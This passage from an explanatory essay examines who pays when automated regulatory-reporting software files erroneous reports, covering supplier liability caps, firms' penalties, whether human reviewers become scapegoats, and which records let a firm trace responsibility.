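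| Customer compensation it can claim | $0, excluded as indirect | $150,000, named as a direct loss |
| Penalty it can claim | $0 | $0 |
| Cap | $200,000 | $1 million |
| Bank recovers | $200,000 | $450,000 |
| Bank bears, of $1.45 million | $1.25 million | $1 million |

The bank bears the penalty in both columns, and it may not be able to shift it by contract. American regulators often make a firm agree in its settlement not to seek reimbursement for the penalty from anyone, including an insurer. FCA rules forbid a firm to insure against an FCA fine or to pay one for an employee. In 2010 an English appeals court stopped the supermarket chain Safeway from recovering a competition penalty from the former directors and employees it blamed, because the law had imposed the penalty on the company for its own wrongdoing. A software supplier could raise the same defence, though it is weaker where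 the firm was not at fault. However, some American companies that sell tax software to consumers promise to repay penalties caused by the software's calculation errors.

Suppliers have a fair argument for capping their liability. A firm that earns $200,000 from a bank cannot insure it against unlimited losses for that price, and the bank controls the settings, the data and the decision to switch on automatic filing. But a supplier that sells software to file reports without review should not be able to use a disclaimer to blame the customer for not reviewing them. A buyer should ask the supplier to drop that disclaimer for any step the product performs automatically.

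Preventing errors is usually worth more than seeking compensation afterwards. According to Mondaq, the FCA recommends that firms consider a contractual right to notice of model changes. The drive-through bank could have tested the update before any report went out if it had been given notice. MidFirst needed only to have the supplier state in writing which customers it checked and how often, and to have someone read the statement.

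### Is the reviewer a scapegoat?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She means that when a system fails, people blame the nearest human, who had little control over it.

So far, the charge is mostly wrong about penalties. The penalties for reporting failures at Commonwealth Bank and Sigma fell on the firms, not on employees who had approved reports. A reviewer who misses an error has not knowingly made a false statement, and the BSA's negligence penalty does not apply to her. The people who have personally paid penalties, such as LaFontaine and Abarca, had power over the system.

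The charge is more plausible inside the firm. A bank can give an analyst a poor review or dismiss her without proving that she knew about the errors, and its internal report on the 900 errors may name the person whose approval is easiest to find. Penalty notices don't record this, so nobody can say how common it is. Professionals who sign under penalty of perjury, such as tax preparers, are also more exposed than a bank's analysts.

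Someone has to be responsible for checking, because if ten people share a queue and none of them answers for it, each can assume that another has checked. The Supreme Court gave a related reason in Boyle's case, that a looser standard would encourage a lax attitude to deadlines. The FCA considers it reasonable to expect senior managers to understand the AI systems they are responsible for, according to HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), though stakeholders in Britain have argued that it is unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI they do not fully understand.

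The reply justifies naming somebody, but not the reviewer in particular. Responsibility makes people careful only about things they can affect, and the contrast in Boyle's case between a deadline and an expert's advice helps identify those things. It is fair to hold an analyst who approves the restaurant owner's report responsible for ignoring a teller's note on her screen. But she could not have detected a note in a branch system the tool never searched, just as Boyle could not have detected a mistake in his lawyer's reading of the tax code. The person who chose which systems the tool searches should answer for that. If she had three seconds per report, the person who set the size of the queue should answer for what she missed.

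An analyst also needs the power to refuse. If she can stop a batch, send a case back without hurting her performance targets, and record an objection, it is reasonable to ask why she didn't. Otherwise, her name on the approval mostly protects the people who designed the queue from blame.

### Records that trace responsibility

A firm can assign blame fairly only if it recorded each decision as it was made. If the log contains only the reviewer's name and the time, the reviewer will always appear responsible.

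| Record | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Dated list of who owns the tool, its rules, its data sources and the filing itself | Which manager had the power to prevent the error |
| Approval of each version and setting, with test results and any objections | Whether the approver knew of the weakness, or never tested for it |
| The supplier's contract, service description and change notices | Whether the supplier did what it promised and warned the firm of changes |
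| Inputs, systems searched and exact software version for each filing | Whether the error came from the data, the tool or a later edit |
| What the reviewer's screen showed, her edits, and the length of the queue that day | Whether she could have found the error |
| The login behind each action, and whether a person or a program used it | Who or what filed the report or changed the control |
| The authority's acceptance or rejection, and who read it | Whether anyone confirmed the filing, as Lee did not |
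| Warnings from staff, customers and auditors, with the replies | When the firm, and which people in it, learned of the problem |

In the drive-through case, these records might show that the supplier's notice mentioned a change to the name field, that the engineer forwarded it, and that the manager approved the update the same afternoon without a test. The supervisor's 90 signatures would then matter little. If the supplier sent no notice, the manager's position improves and the bank has a much better claim under the contract.

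A penalty can come seven years after a fault begins, so these records have to last at least that long. They also have to remain available after the supplier's contract ends. If a bank keeps its only copy of the logs in the supplier's system, the supplier may control the evidence in a dispute over who is at fault.
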